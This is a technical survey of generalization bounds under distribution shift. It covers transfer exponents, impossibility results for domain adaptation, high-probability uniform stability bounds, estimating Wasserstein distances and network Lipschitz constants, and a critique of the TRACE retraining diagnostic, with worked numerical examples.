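W1 does not appear in this inequality. For two features spread evenly around the unit circle, s = 0.5 and the factor is 4.8. With 10,000 examples, the excess risk is at most 0.04 on P and therefore at most 0.19 on Q, however far the inputs move within the unit disc. With a million examples, the bound on Q falls to 0.019, whereas the central theorem gives 0.204 for a shift of only 0.05. The inequality fails if some direction never varies in training, because s is then 0.

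### Converting training excess into target excess

That inequality is an instance of a more general idea. Instead of asking how far apart P and Q are, we can ask how much excess risk a model may have on Q if it has little on P. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, do this for classifiers under the 0–1 loss. Write E_P(h) and E_Q(h) for the excess error of a classifier h on the two distributions. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C,

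C E_P(h) ≥ E_Q(h)^ρ for every allowed classifier h

If ρ = 1, the target excess is at most proportional to the training excess, as in the logistic case. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, a training excess of 0.0001 guarantees a target excess of at most 0.01. In both cases the target excess goes to zero as the training sample grows. A bound with a fixed shift term cannot show this.

Their examples are cases where distances do badly:

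- The inputs lie on the surface of one sphere under P and of a larger sphere with the same centre under Q, spread evenly in both cases, and the classifiers are linear separators through the centre. Each separator makes the same share of mistakes on both, so ρ = 1 and C = 1. W1 is the difference between the radii, which can be as large as we like, and density ratios are undefined.
- The classifiers are thresholds on a line, the correct threshold is 0, and target inputs are uniform around it. Training inputs on the positive side have a density proportional to t, so few of them lie near 0. A threshold misplaced by t > 0 has an error of order t on the target but only t² in training, so ρ = 2. In the opposite direction, from Q to P, the exponent is 1.
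- If training inputs instead crowd around 0, with density proportional to 1/√|t|, then ρ = 1/2. The target error falls like 1/n² with training data, but only like 1/n with data from the target itself. They call this super-transfer.

They also prove rates that depend on both sample sizes, with lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. If P and Q have equally noisy labels, n training examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so when ρ = 2, 10,000 training examples are worth about 100 target examples.

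However, the exponent is infinite whenever the best classifier for P is not also optimal on Q, because E_P is then zero for a classifier with positive E_Q. The analogous exponent is also infinite in the linear-loss problem above. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a version that stays finite in such cases, but it adds the target excess of the best classifier for P, which does not shrink with n. The exponent also depends on target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's learner doesn't need to know ρ, but it does need some labelled target data to choose safely between the two samples.

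*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) replaces the power law with the whole curve relating training excess risk to target excess risk. Its weak modulus of transfer at ε is the largest target excess risk of any allowed model whose training excess risk is at most ε. No guarantee that uses only the training excess risk can be smaller. Switching from P to Q and back adds at most L_z W1 each time, so the modulus is at most ε + 2L_z W1. The modulus equals this bound in the linear-loss problem. Hanneke and Kpotufe add that their measures of relatedness are unknown in advance and impractical to estimate.

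Even the modulus is slightly too large in the unused-coordinate example. Putting weight on the new coordinate doesn't change a model's risk on P, so the maximum includes models that do this, although the penalty ensures that the learner never returns them. The effect is small, since the modulus at ε = 0 is at most 0.001 if the best model has length 1.

*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) calculates such a curve exactly for the hinge loss, for a learner that trains on a weighted mixture of data from P and Q. At each input, take the probability density of a positive example minus that of a negative one. The mixture's difference is the weighted average of the differences for P and Q. If the difference at some input is 0.2 for the target and −0.3 for P, the best classifier for the mixture predicts the wrong label there once P has more than 40% of the weight. Above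 that weight, even a learner that learns the mixture perfectly has some excess risk on the target. The calculation requires knowing both distributions, which a learner never does.

### What no learner can do without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might let an algorithm use unlabelled target inputs to avoid the shift term: covariate shift, similar input distributions (measured by a version of the discrepancy distance), and the existence of one allowed classifier with low error on both distributions. The second and third assumptions together are enough, but covariate shift with only one of the others is not. In that case, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target inputs gives an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

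One of their constructions uses threshold classifiers on a line. Training inputs are the odd multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, all with label 0. Target inputs are the even multiples, with labels either all 0 or all 1. No input occurs in both training and target data, so a single P(y|x) fits both distributions and covariate shift holds in either case. By Zhao's argument about regions that the training data never cover, the learner's errors in the two cases add up to 1.

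The Wasserstein distance between the inputs alone is about 0.001 here. But if the target labels are all 1, the distance between labelled examples is at least 1, so the central theorem's bound is rightly large. Computing that distance requires target labels.

Importance weighting has the same problem. In another pair of examples, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The allowed classifiers predict 1 to the left of a threshold and 0 to the right. The best threshold for the training distribution is 0.7, which is wrong only between 0.9 and 1. Now let all the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If they follow the training rule, the unweighted learner is wrong on all of them and the weighted learner is right. Covariate shift moves the best model here because no threshold matches the true rule. If the target labels are all 0 instead, the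 unweighted learner is right everywhere and the weighted learner is wrong everywhere. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases.

Milder assumptions rule out such extremes but can still require enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume covariate shift, and that every target input is at least half as likely under P as under Q. The learner also knows that the target labels are all 0 or all 1, so a single labelled target example would settle the matter. Without one, according to the statement in the survey by Redko and colleagues, a learner that must have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a total sample of at least

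√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

when there are N possible inputs. For ε = δ = 0.05 and a trillion inputs, that is about 900,000 examples. The square root suggests the birthday problem, since the learner finds out which label applies only when a target input coincides with a labelled training input. Requiring the labelling rule to be Lipschitz gives a similar bound that grows exponentially with the number of features. Most of the sample may be unlabelled, which makes the result less discouraging than it looks.

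Learning features that make the two input distributions look alike does not remove the difficulty either. In an example from *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019), the feature map gives positive target examples the same features as negative training examples, and vice versa. W1 between the two feature distributions is zero and the training error is small, but every target prediction is wrong.

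### The case for a worst-case term

The central theorem covers every Q within a given distance of P, so its bound must be large enough for the worst such Q. For particular pairs P and Q, it can overstate the harm. Hanneke and Kpotufe object in their 2020 paper that bounds with a fixed divergence term make it seem impossible to reach zero target error unless the divergence is negligible, which their examples contradict. For a guarantee that covers every Q, however, the problem with all the training examples at 0 shows that the limit comes from the information available and not from a flaw in the proof. In that problem, any guarantee smaller than L_z W1 would be wrong for one of the two targets, whichever learner was used.

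More training data would not change this. Chen and Feng study a class of problems in which the boundary for P may be tilted by up to τ relative to the boundary for Q. They prove that, up to constant factors, m examples from P are equivalent to s²/(1/m + τ²) target examples, where s measures how strongly the labels under P point in the target's direction. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this formula gives about 24.8 target examples for 10,000 examples from P, and 25 for an unlimited number.

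A tighter bound needs a smaller set of possible shifts, which the user can sometimes supply easily. In the border-pixel example, suppose the user knows that only coordinates that were always zero in training will change. We can then measure the distance between examples on the other coordinates alone, which makes W1 zero. The learned model ignores the changed coordinates on every sample, so the proof still works against any comparison model that ignores them too, and the bound falls from 0.24 to 0.04.

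## How tight is the stability term?

Without the shift term, the bound in the border-pixel example is 0.04, half from the penalty and half from the stability term. Both halves describe an average over training samples. Someone who trains a model once wants a bound that holds for nearly every sample, say 99% of them, which is harder to prove. The best bound of this kind, up to constants, became known only in August 2026.

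### One training run

Let δ be the failure chance, the fraction of training samples for which the guarantee may fail. Let M be the loss range, the largest possible loss minus the smallest, which is 2 in the worked example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) bound how far the gap R_P(w_S) − R_S(w_S) can move when one training example changes. The risk moves by at most β, and the training loss moves by at most β on the examples the two samples share, plus M/n for the replaced one. The gap therefore moves by at most 2β + M/n.

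McDiarmid's inequality covers any function of n independent variables that moves by at most c when one of them changes. Such a function exceeds its mean by more than c√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. The mean gap is at most β, so with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ β + (2β + M/n) √(n log(1/δ)/2)

In the worked example, β = 0.02, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, and the bound is 6.1, three times the loss range. More data don't help, because the λ that is best on average makes β equal to L_wB/√n, so the main part of the bound is L_wB√(2 log(1/δ)), which is 6.07 at every sample size. A stronger penalty helps a little. At λ = 0.17, the penalty cost and the stability term add up to 0.70, and with λ chosen in this way the total falls only like n^(−1/4). The model w = 0, which needs no data, already has an excess risk of at most 0.566.

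The argument is loose because it adds the change in the risk to the change in the training loss. A slightly different model has slightly different losses on both fresh and training examples, so most of the change should cancel in the gap. If the change in loss were a fixed function of size β, its average over n training examples would differ from its expectation by only about β/√n. Adding n such differences with random signs gives about β, rather than β√n. This is only a heuristic, because the change in loss depends on the sample.

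### Removing the factor of √n

Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first progress by showing that, for losses between 0 and 1, the mean squared gap is at most of order β² + 1/n, as the heuristic suggests. They also improved the bound for a single sample. In a second paper, in 2019, they made the stability term proportional to β, up to two logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof, weakened the dependence on n, and asked whether the remaining log n was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved in August that it is unnecessary.

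Each bound also has a sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n), which is about 0.04 in the worked example. The table gives the stability terms, with every constant set to 1.

| result | stability term | worked example | order when β ≈ 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√(n log(1/δ)) | 4.3 | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(βM log(1/δ)) | 0.43 | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | β log n log(n/δ) | 2.5 | (log n)²/√n |
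| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019 | β log n log(1/δ) | 0.85 | log n/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | β log(1/δ) | 0.09 | 1/√n |

The new theorem bounds the moments of the gap. For every p ≥ 2,

(E|gap|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 33pβ + M√(2p/n)

The proof begins with a reduction from the 2019 paper. For each position i, a model is trained with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, and gᵢ is that model's risk minus its loss at zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. The model was not trained on zᵢ, so gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ. The sum of the gᵢ differs from n times the gap by at most 2nβ. One part of gᵢ depends only on zᵢ, and these parts are independent, so they produce the sampling term. The remainder hᵢ also depends on the other examples, but changing any one of them changes hᵢ by at most 2β.

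The 2019 proof sorted the examples into nested blocks and added up a contribution from each of log₂ n levels, which produced the log n. The new proof handles all the examples at once. It first treats each example as a coin flip, +1 or −1, and bounds the average of an exponential of the sum of the hᵢ. One factor in that bound is the expected number of fixed points of a random map on the 2ⁿ patterns of signs. Two patterns that differ in s places can both be fixed only if s independent random numbers all land in intervals whose lengths are proportional to (s − 1)/n. The probability of this is small enough to offset the number of such pairs, so the expected number of fixed points stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n. For general examples, the proof draws a second sample and uses coin flips to choose between the two candidates for each position.

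### The constants in the worked example

Markov's inequality turns the moments into a guarantee for one run. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|gap| ≤ e[33β log(e²/δ) + M√((2/n) log(e²/δ))]

For β = 0.02 and a failure chance of 1%, the new bound is 12, which is six times the loss range and twice the bound from 2002. If λ shrinks in the usual way, the new bound falls below the old one at about 39,000 examples and below the loss range at about 363,000. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen published a different proof that also covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients. Its stability term is 84β log(e²/δ), which still gives a bound of 11 in the worked example.

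The November paper also has a much better constant for the second moment. In the worked example, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.081. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap then bounds the gap by 0.81 for 99% of samples and by 0.26 for 90%. This bound grows as 1/√δ as the failure probability δ shrinks, but at this β it remains the better one until δ is well below one in 10,000.

For this example, a class-based argument gives a better bound without using stability. The models are linear and have length at most 2, so the argument bounds all their gaps at once by 2L_wB/√n + M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.07. Single-run stability bounds matter most for convex losses that aren't of this linear kind, such as the earlier problem of finding a centre.

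The shift inequality holds for every sample, so in the worked example the target gap is at most 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.17 for the same 99% of samples.

### A learner that attains the bound

A proof that uses only β, M and n cannot improve on β log(1/δ). Earlier lower bounds did not establish this. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs stable learners whose gap is of order β + M/√n, but only with constant probability, which leaves the dependence on δ open. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy matched the dependence on p for sums of weakly dependent functions, but those functions can be as large as nβ, so no learner with a bounded loss produces them.

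Clipping doesn't fix that example. Suppose a learner sums n random signs to get T and predicts with amplitude βT. Its gap is βT²/n, which reaches βp with probability of order e^(−p). On those samples the amplitude is about β√(np), so clipping it to the loss range M takes effect once p exceeds M²/(β²n). But βp exceeds the sampling term M√(p/n) only above the same threshold, so clipping removes the part of the tail that the example was meant to show.

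Dewasurendra (2026) solved this in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* with a learner that spreads the coincidence over many features. The task is regression with absolute loss and all labels zero, so the loss equals the prediction. The prediction is M/2 minus three terms, each of which averages to zero on fresh examples. The risk is therefore M/2 for every training sample, and the gap between risk and training error is the sum of the three terms, averaged over the training examples.

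- One term is a random sign in the input, multiplied by M/4. The learner ignores the training data here, and the average of n signs gives the usual sampling error.
- Another term is a memory. Each input falls into one of 8n² cells and carries a sign. The learner stores the sign that it saw in each cell and lowers its prediction by up to β/4 when the same sign comes up there again. Training examples rarely share a cell, so nearly all of them get the full discount. A fresh example gets none on average.
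- The last term uses a huge number of features that are pure coin flips. The learner gives a feature no weight until its signs in the training sample add up to nearly n/4. Beyond that threshold the weight rises by β/2 per unit, up to a cap proportional to βp.

Replacing one example changes a feature's sum by at most 2 and its weight by at most β. The prediction depends only on the largest weighted features, so it is stable however many features there are. With probability of order e^(−p/2), exactly one feature passes the threshold by enough to reach the cap. The learner then relies on a feature that was positive by chance in at least five eighths of its training examples and has no predictive value on new ones. This lowers the training loss by an amount of order βp. Dewasurendra includes features with caps of several sizes, each four times the last, so that a single learner covers all confidence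 levels down to e^(−cn), for some constant c.

This learner is impractical, since its number of features is exponential in n, but it shows that any analysis that uses only β and the loss range must keep the term β log(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give another construction in their November paper. For every n and every p ≥ 1, its gap is at least 1/256 of min(M, βp + M√(p/n)) with probability at least e^(−p). In the worked example, this lower bound is 0.0005 at probability 1%, while the best upper bound from β alone is 0.81. The two bounds agree on how the worst case scales but leave its size very uncertain.

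### Random labels and exact fits

Another objection is that uniform stability does not depend on the data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised the labels of a standard set of photographs and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Uniform stability is a maximum over all samples, so it has the same value for true labels as for random ones.

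If binary labels are coin flips, no model has a logistic risk below log 2, or about 0.693. The average bound |E gap| ≤ β therefore implies that a β-stable learner has an average training loss of at least 0.693 − β on such data. A learner that reaches an average training loss of 0.1 on random labels has β of at least 0.59, and the same β applies when the labels are real, even if the gap is small.

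The penalty prevents the learner in the worked example from fitting random labels. If the 10,000 inputs are orthogonal and their labels are chosen by coin flip, each training example gets a margin of about 0.005, the training loss is 0.0025 below log 2, and the gap is 0.0025. If every example is instead the same input with the same label, all samples are identical and the gap is zero. The bound is 0.02 in both cases.

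The bound on β, 2L_w²/(λn), goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, even though models that fit their training data exactly can predict well. At n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0001, the bound equals the whole loss range. For example, suppose least squares without a penalty has one input that is always 0.001 and a label that always equals the input. Every sample gives w = 1, which has no error. But uniform stability also covers replacements that P never generates, such as the input 1 with label −1. That one example outweighs the 9,999 others and moves w to −0.98, which raises the loss at input 1 with label 1 from 0 to 3.9.

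A learner that fits its training data exactly can still be stable on average. Its training loss is zero, so its gap equals its risk. If it predicts well, its average gap is therefore small, which by the renaming argument means that it is stable on average. Only the worst-case definition fails to capture this. Bounds based on the size of the class have a similar difficulty, and Zhao notes that they can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit the training data exactly, known as interpolating models.

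### Averaging over the training distribution

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the 2017 objection as a reason to use on-average stability, which averages over the algorithm's randomness and over a sample, replacement point and test point all drawn from P. Their stability bound ε can depend on P and on the initial model w₁.

They study a single pass over the data with step sizes c/√t at step t. For a convex and smooth loss, after T steps, ε is of order

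√(c(R_P(w₁) − R*)) T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

where R* is the lowest risk and σ² limits the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The uniform bound of Hardt and colleagues is of order √T/n under the same assumptions. After one pass over 10,000 examples, √T/n is 0.01 and T^(1/4)/n is 0.001, so a good starting point and little gradient noise can make the bound about ten times smaller, leaving constants aside. If the gradients are noisy, the σ term dominates and there is no gain in the rate.

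For non-convex losses, the data-dependent bound uses the curvature of the loss around the starting point w₁ instead of its largest curvature anywhere. With steps of size c/t and T = n, the bound scales like n^(−1/(1+ca)), where a combines the average curvature at w₁ with terms for the starting risk and the gradient noise. Training that begins in a flat region with low risk is therefore more stable. This suggests choosing a starting point, for example among several source models, by estimating the risk and curvature of each on the available data and taking the one with the smallest bound. In experiments on non-convex problems, the data-dependent bound was tighter than the worst-case one.

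### Faster rates when good models agree

The sampling term M√(log(1/δ)/n) arises even when estimating the risk of a single fixed model, so greater stability cannot remove it from a bound on the gap. Bounds on excess risk can be tighter, because excess risk involves only the difference between two models' losses. If the learned model is nearly as good as the best one, the two often have nearly the same loss on each example, and then the average difference over n examples fluctuates very little.

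The Bernstein condition makes this exact. It requires a constant K such that each model w has a best model u with

E[(ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(u, z))²] ≤ K [R_P(w) − R_P(u)]

Suppose the loss is λ-strongly convex in w and changes at a rate of at most L_w. The left side is then at most L_w²‖w − u‖², and strong convexity limits ‖w − u‖² to 2/λ times the excess risk, so K = 2L_w²/λ works. In *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021), Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved that an exact minimiser of training loss then has excess risk of order

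(β log n + (M + K)/n) log(1/δ)

for all but a fraction δ of samples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the log n here too, in their November paper.

The difference shows up when a learner estimates a mean by returning the sample average. If the data vectors have length at most 1 and the loss is half the squared distance, β is at most 6/n. The November paper needs the condition only for the variance of the loss difference, not its mean square, and K = 2 is enough for that. With a million examples and a 1% failure chance, its bound on excess risk is about 0.0034, whereas the August bound on the gap is 0.023. The actual excess risk averages at most 0.0000005, so the constants are again very loose.

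When the curvature comes only from the penalty, the gain is smaller. For this report's regularised learner, the November paper gives a version of the earlier excess-risk bound that holds for a single run. The bound is the penalty term plus a constant times (L_w + λB)² log(1/δ)/(λn), with no separate sampling term. The best λ and the resulting bound are both still of order 1/√n.

### Certificates for one data set

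Another refinement is to compute stability for the user's own data set. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do this with Abstract Gradient Training, which runs the training procedure on intervals instead of numbers. At each step, the interval for each parameter contains every value that the parameter could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. Passing a test input through the network with these interval weights gives an interval for the loss on that input, and changing up to k training examples can change the loss by at most the width of that interval. The method requires neither convexity nor a known Lipschitz constant.

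A certificate for one data set doesn't bound the average gap, because other samples from P may be less stable. They therefore take a discounted maximum. If ε(S) is the stability at the data set S, and d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which S and S* differ, let

B(S) = max over S* of ε(S*) e^(−b d(S, S*))

Replacing one example changes log B by at most b, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to log B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed sample, the average gap is at most

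B(S) exp(b√(n log(1/δ)/2) + nb²/8)

With the default b = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 at every sample size. A certificate that allows k changed examples is also valid for fewer changes, so a few runs are enough to bound the maximum.

The experiments were small. They covered a synthetic problem with two interlocking crescents, odd versus even handwritten digits, animals versus vehicles in ImageNet photographs, and hate speech detection from the embeddings of three language models. Except in the synthetic problem, the training sets had 500 examples, and the certified networks were trained on fixed features and had 16 hidden units by default. Computing 100 certificates for a model trained for 100 steps took between 2 and 3.5 seconds. The certified bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other guaranteed bounds and close to numerical approximations without guarantees.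 One of these approximations, based on the bound of Kuzborskij and Lampert, repeatedly fell below the true gap on the synthetic data. The certificates were looser for deeper networks and tighter with stronger gradient clipping. In the synthetic problem, the test point with the worst stability usually lay far from any data, which illustrates why uniform stability is so pessimistic.

Ordinary held-out testing can give a tighter bound. The version of the result that averages over test points usually estimates that average from held-out data. With 1,000 held-out examples, 100 certificates and 5% failure chances, the estimation error alone keeps the final bound above about 0.075M at the default b. By Hoeffding's inequality, using the same 1,000 examples as an ordinary test set would bound the trained model's risk to within 0.039M of its test loss. The certificate is more useful for questions about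 the training procedure, such as how much any single example could have mattered.

It also bounds the average gap rather than the gap of the particular trained model. To bound that model's gap, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use the 2002 formula with certified constants. At n = 500 and δ = 0.05, that formula multiplies the largest certified change in loss, over all data sets and test points, by 56.

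### What the refinements give on the target

Uniform stability stays the same whatever P and Q are, but most of the refinements depend on P:

| property | averages over | changes with P | limits the effect of one example at points from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform stability | nothing | no | yes |
| data-dependent uniform stability | training samples | yes | yes, on average over samples |
| on-average stability | samples, replacements and test points | yes | no |
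| Bernstein condition | examples | yes | no |
| certificate, worst test point | nothing, for the observed sample | no | yes, for the observed sample |
| certificate, average test point | test points from P | yes | no |

A user who retrains on data from a new hospital has to establish on-average stability or the Bernstein condition again, but 2L_w²/(λn) needs no change.

All of them can still be used in the target bounds, which use stability only on P, but they do not change the shift term. In the worked example, even a perfect stability argument that allowed λ to go to zero would lower the bound only from 0.24 to 0.2.

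Without the cap on the length of w, letting λ go to zero can make the target risk large. Suppose every training input is 0.001, the labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner is least squares without a penalty. Its predictions on P are the average label, as in the toy case, so with 10,000 examples the average gap is 0.0002 and the learner is very stable on average. But the weight that produces those predictions is 1,000 times the average label, typically about 10 in size. If the target inputs are all 1, with the same random labels, the average risk is 101, compared with 1 for w = 0. On-average stability does not reflect this increase, because it involves only test points from P. A penalty with λ = 0.01 cuts the typical weight to 0.002 and reduces the target risk to almost exactly 1.

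## Can the quantities in the bound be measured on real data?

For a linear model, the user can compute every quantity in the stability term 2L_w²/(λn) before training. The shift term 2L_z W1(P, Q) is harder to measure because nobody observes P or Q directly, so W1 has to come from samples or an assumption. For a neural network, L_z is also hard to find.

### Estimating W1 from samples

The obvious method is to draw n examples from each distribution and compute W1 between the two samples, which means finding the cheapest way to pair up the points. For inputs with d coordinates, where d is more than 2, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/d), and *TRACE* adds a correction of this order to its bound. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 takes 20^d examples:

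| coordinates | examples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 10 trillion |
| 100 | 10^130 |

Even an error of 0.05 is as large as the whole shift in the worked example.

In high dimensions the sample distance is usually far too large, because random points are almost never close together. Suppose P and Q are both uniform on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and we draw 10,000 points from each. Each point's nearest neighbour in the other sample is typically about 1.1 away, so the sample distance is at least about 1.1, although the true W1 is zero. With L_z = 2 the shift term would be 4.4, more than twice the full range of the loss.

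The sample distance is still a valid upper limit, apart from a small correction. For any fixed 1-Lipschitz function, the difference between its two sample averages is, on average, the true difference between its means. The sample distance is the largest such difference, so on average it is at least W1(P, Q). Replacing one example changes it by at most D/n, where D is the largest distance between two examples. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

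W1(P, Q) ≤ sample distance + D√(log(1/δ)/n)

For D = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.035 in any dimension, so bounded inputs do not need a correction of order n^(−1/d). In high dimensions the limit still holds but is useless. Showing that W1 is large is much easier, since the difference in means of any 1-Lipschitz function is a lower limit on W1.

The central theorem needs only an upper limit on the population distance, which can come from an assumption instead of samples. If an engineer knows that a new scanner changes no image by more than 0.05, then W1 ≤ 0.05. Paired measurements can also provide a limit. If a hospital scans 1,000 patients on both machines, the average distance between a patient's two images estimates the expected distance under one coupling, which is at least W1. If no pair can be more than 0.2 apart, this average is at most 0.008 too low with 95% confidence,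 however many pixels the images have. The guarantee then depends on the engineer being right, or on the scanned patients being representative of future ones.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, try to remove the upward bias. They split each sample in half. The distance between a half from P and a half from Q reflects both the shift and the sampling noise, while the distance between two halves from the same distribution reflects only noise. They average the squared distances of each kind, subtract the same-distribution average from the other, and take the square root. Squares are suitable because in high dimensions a shift is nearly perpendicular to the random differences between points. With normal distributions in 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

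The corrected estimate can fall below W1, so it is no longer an upper limit. It can also depend on very small differences. In the sphere example, a shift of 0.05 would raise the sample distance of 1.1 by only about 0.001. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the estimate converges, but their result holds only above an unspecified sample size. The concentration lemma they quote for sample distances needs more than about ε^(−(d+2)) examples for an error of ε, or about 4 × 10^15 for ε = 0.05 and d = 10 coordinates.

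### The slope of a neural network

For the logistic loss of a linear model, L_z is the length of w. The multiclass case is almost as easy to compute. Chen and Xia show that the predicted probabilities change with the input at a rate of at most D_W/(2√2), where D_W is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, and that the constant 1/(2√2) cannot be made smaller.

A network's slope is at most the product of the largest stretching factors of its layers. This limit always holds but is often much too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that each stretch by at most 2 give a limit of 1,024, and a shift of 0.05 then gives a shift term of about 100. For small networks, Chen and Xia certify a constant with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices. They acknowledge that constants for large networks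 such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, remain difficult to analyse.

*TRACE* instead uses the 99th percentile of gradient norms, which is not a guaranteed limit, and estimating it adds uncertainty. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the computed value is guaranteed only to be at least the true 94.7th percentile. Narrowing the uncertainty to one percentage point takes about 18,500 examples. Even the exact percentile can miss a steep region between the data points. For example, a network's output may be almost constant on each of two clusters of inputs and switch sharply in between. Its gradient is then close to zero at every example, yet moving an example from one cluster to the other can change the loss by its full range.

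### Features and smoothed transport

Distances between raw pixels mean little, so most applications compare features h(x), such as the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. This can still give a valid bound if the model's prediction is a linear function of h(x), because we can then treat h(x) as the input and use the slope of the last layer. Chen and Xia do this with 128 features for a small network and 2,048 for ResNet-50. But the distance must include labels because, as shown earlier, two distributions can have identical features and opposite labels.

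The bound can fail if the features come from a network other than the model under study. *TRACE* measures distances with a frozen ResNet-50 and assumes that the feature map h preserves the distances between images up to a constant factor, set to 1 by default. A continuous map from about 150,000 pixel values to 2,048 features can't do this for all images. Two images may have identical features, and so a distance of zero, while the model under study gives them different outputs.

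Entropic optimal transport, the smoothed version of W1, adds β times a relative entropy to the cost of each transport plan. The entropy measures how far the plan is from pairing points at random. Adding this term makes the best plan unique and much faster to compute. Since the entropy is never negative, the smoothed cost is an upper bound on W1. Two common changes remove this guarantee: subtracting the cost of transporting each sample to itself, which corrects the bias, and using squared distances. *TRACE* makes both changes, so its value for a translation of 0.05 is 0.0025, a twentieth of W1.

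### A diagnosis for retrained models

*TRACE* (February 2026) considers a hospital that trained a model on its own scans and retrains it on scans from a second hospital. The question is how much the new model's risk on the first hospital's patients can differ from the old one's. Let P be the distribution at the first hospital and Q the distribution at the second. The old model w_old learns from a sample S from P, and the new model w_new from a sample T from Q. The bound on the change in risk on P follows a chain through the two training losses:

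R_P(w_old) → R_S(w_old) → R_T(w_new) → R_Q(w_new) → R_P(w_new)

By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of four parts:

- the old model's generalisation gap on P, estimated from held-out data
- the difference between the two models' training losses
- the new model's generalisation gap on Q, estimated in the same way
- the change in the new model's risk between Q and P, which is at most its L_z times W1

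The difference in training losses is already known, but the paper splits it into the effect of the data and the effect of retraining to find its cause. The effect of the data is the change in the old model's average loss from S to T, which is at most its slope times the sample distance, plus a term for random labels. For cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the logistic loss, the effect of retraining is at most √2 times the average distance between the two models' outputs on T.

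The hospital could also measure the change directly by testing both models on labelled data held out from P. The paper acknowledges that this is straightforward and presents the decomposition as an explanation of the change.

Its theoretical check uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty, and unlimited data. The inputs are standard normal under P, and under Q their mean moves by a vector μ. The paper's own formulas show that the learned model, and therefore its risk on P, changes by an amount of order ‖μ‖². This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the true change in risk is proportional to ‖μ‖, as the shift term is, and that the bound therefore scales correctly. For example, with one input, a true weight of 1 and the penalty 0.1w², a shift of 0.1 changes the risk on P by −0.00015, and a shift of 0.05 changes it by −0.00004. Halving the shift halves the bound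 but divides the true change by four, and the new model is slightly better on P.

The synthetic experiments used two datasets in the plane: two Gaussian blobs that the shift rotates and translates, and two interlocking crescents that it twists. These are typical results with 2,000 examples:

| problem | true change in risk on P | estimated bound |
|---|---|---|
| blobs, translation 0.25 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
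| blobs, translation 1 | 0.71 | 32.7 |
| crescents, mild twist | 0.012 | 0.81 |
| crescents, severe twist | 0.33 | 21.5 |

The estimates are 45 to 70 times the true change, and they omit the terms for sampling error. By the paper's formula, these terms would add about 2.4 when each failure probability is 5%. With the model's outputs clipped to between −10 and 10, the paper takes the largest loss for two classes to be 10.7, but the loss can reach 20. Using 20 instead, the terms would add about 4.5.

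A simplified score, which adds the distance between the models' outputs to a rescaled shift term, did much better at ranking. Its rank correlation with the true change (1 means the two rankings agree perfectly) was 0.98 for the blobs and 0.82 for the crescents. Replacing transport distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average kernel features, gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.76.

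### Ranking harm on real images

The paper also used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. In one experiment, a model already trained on photographs then learned from labelled paintings, with 50 added in each round. One policy chose the paintings closest to the photographs in transport distance, and the other chose the closest in MMD. The table gives the distance between the old and new models' outputs, and the change in error on photographs in percentage points.

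| labelled paintings | output distance, transport | change in error, transport | output distance, MMD | change in error, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.2 | 5.82 | 27.8 | 3.35 |
| 100 | 48.9 | 8.71 | 39.1 | 3.69 |
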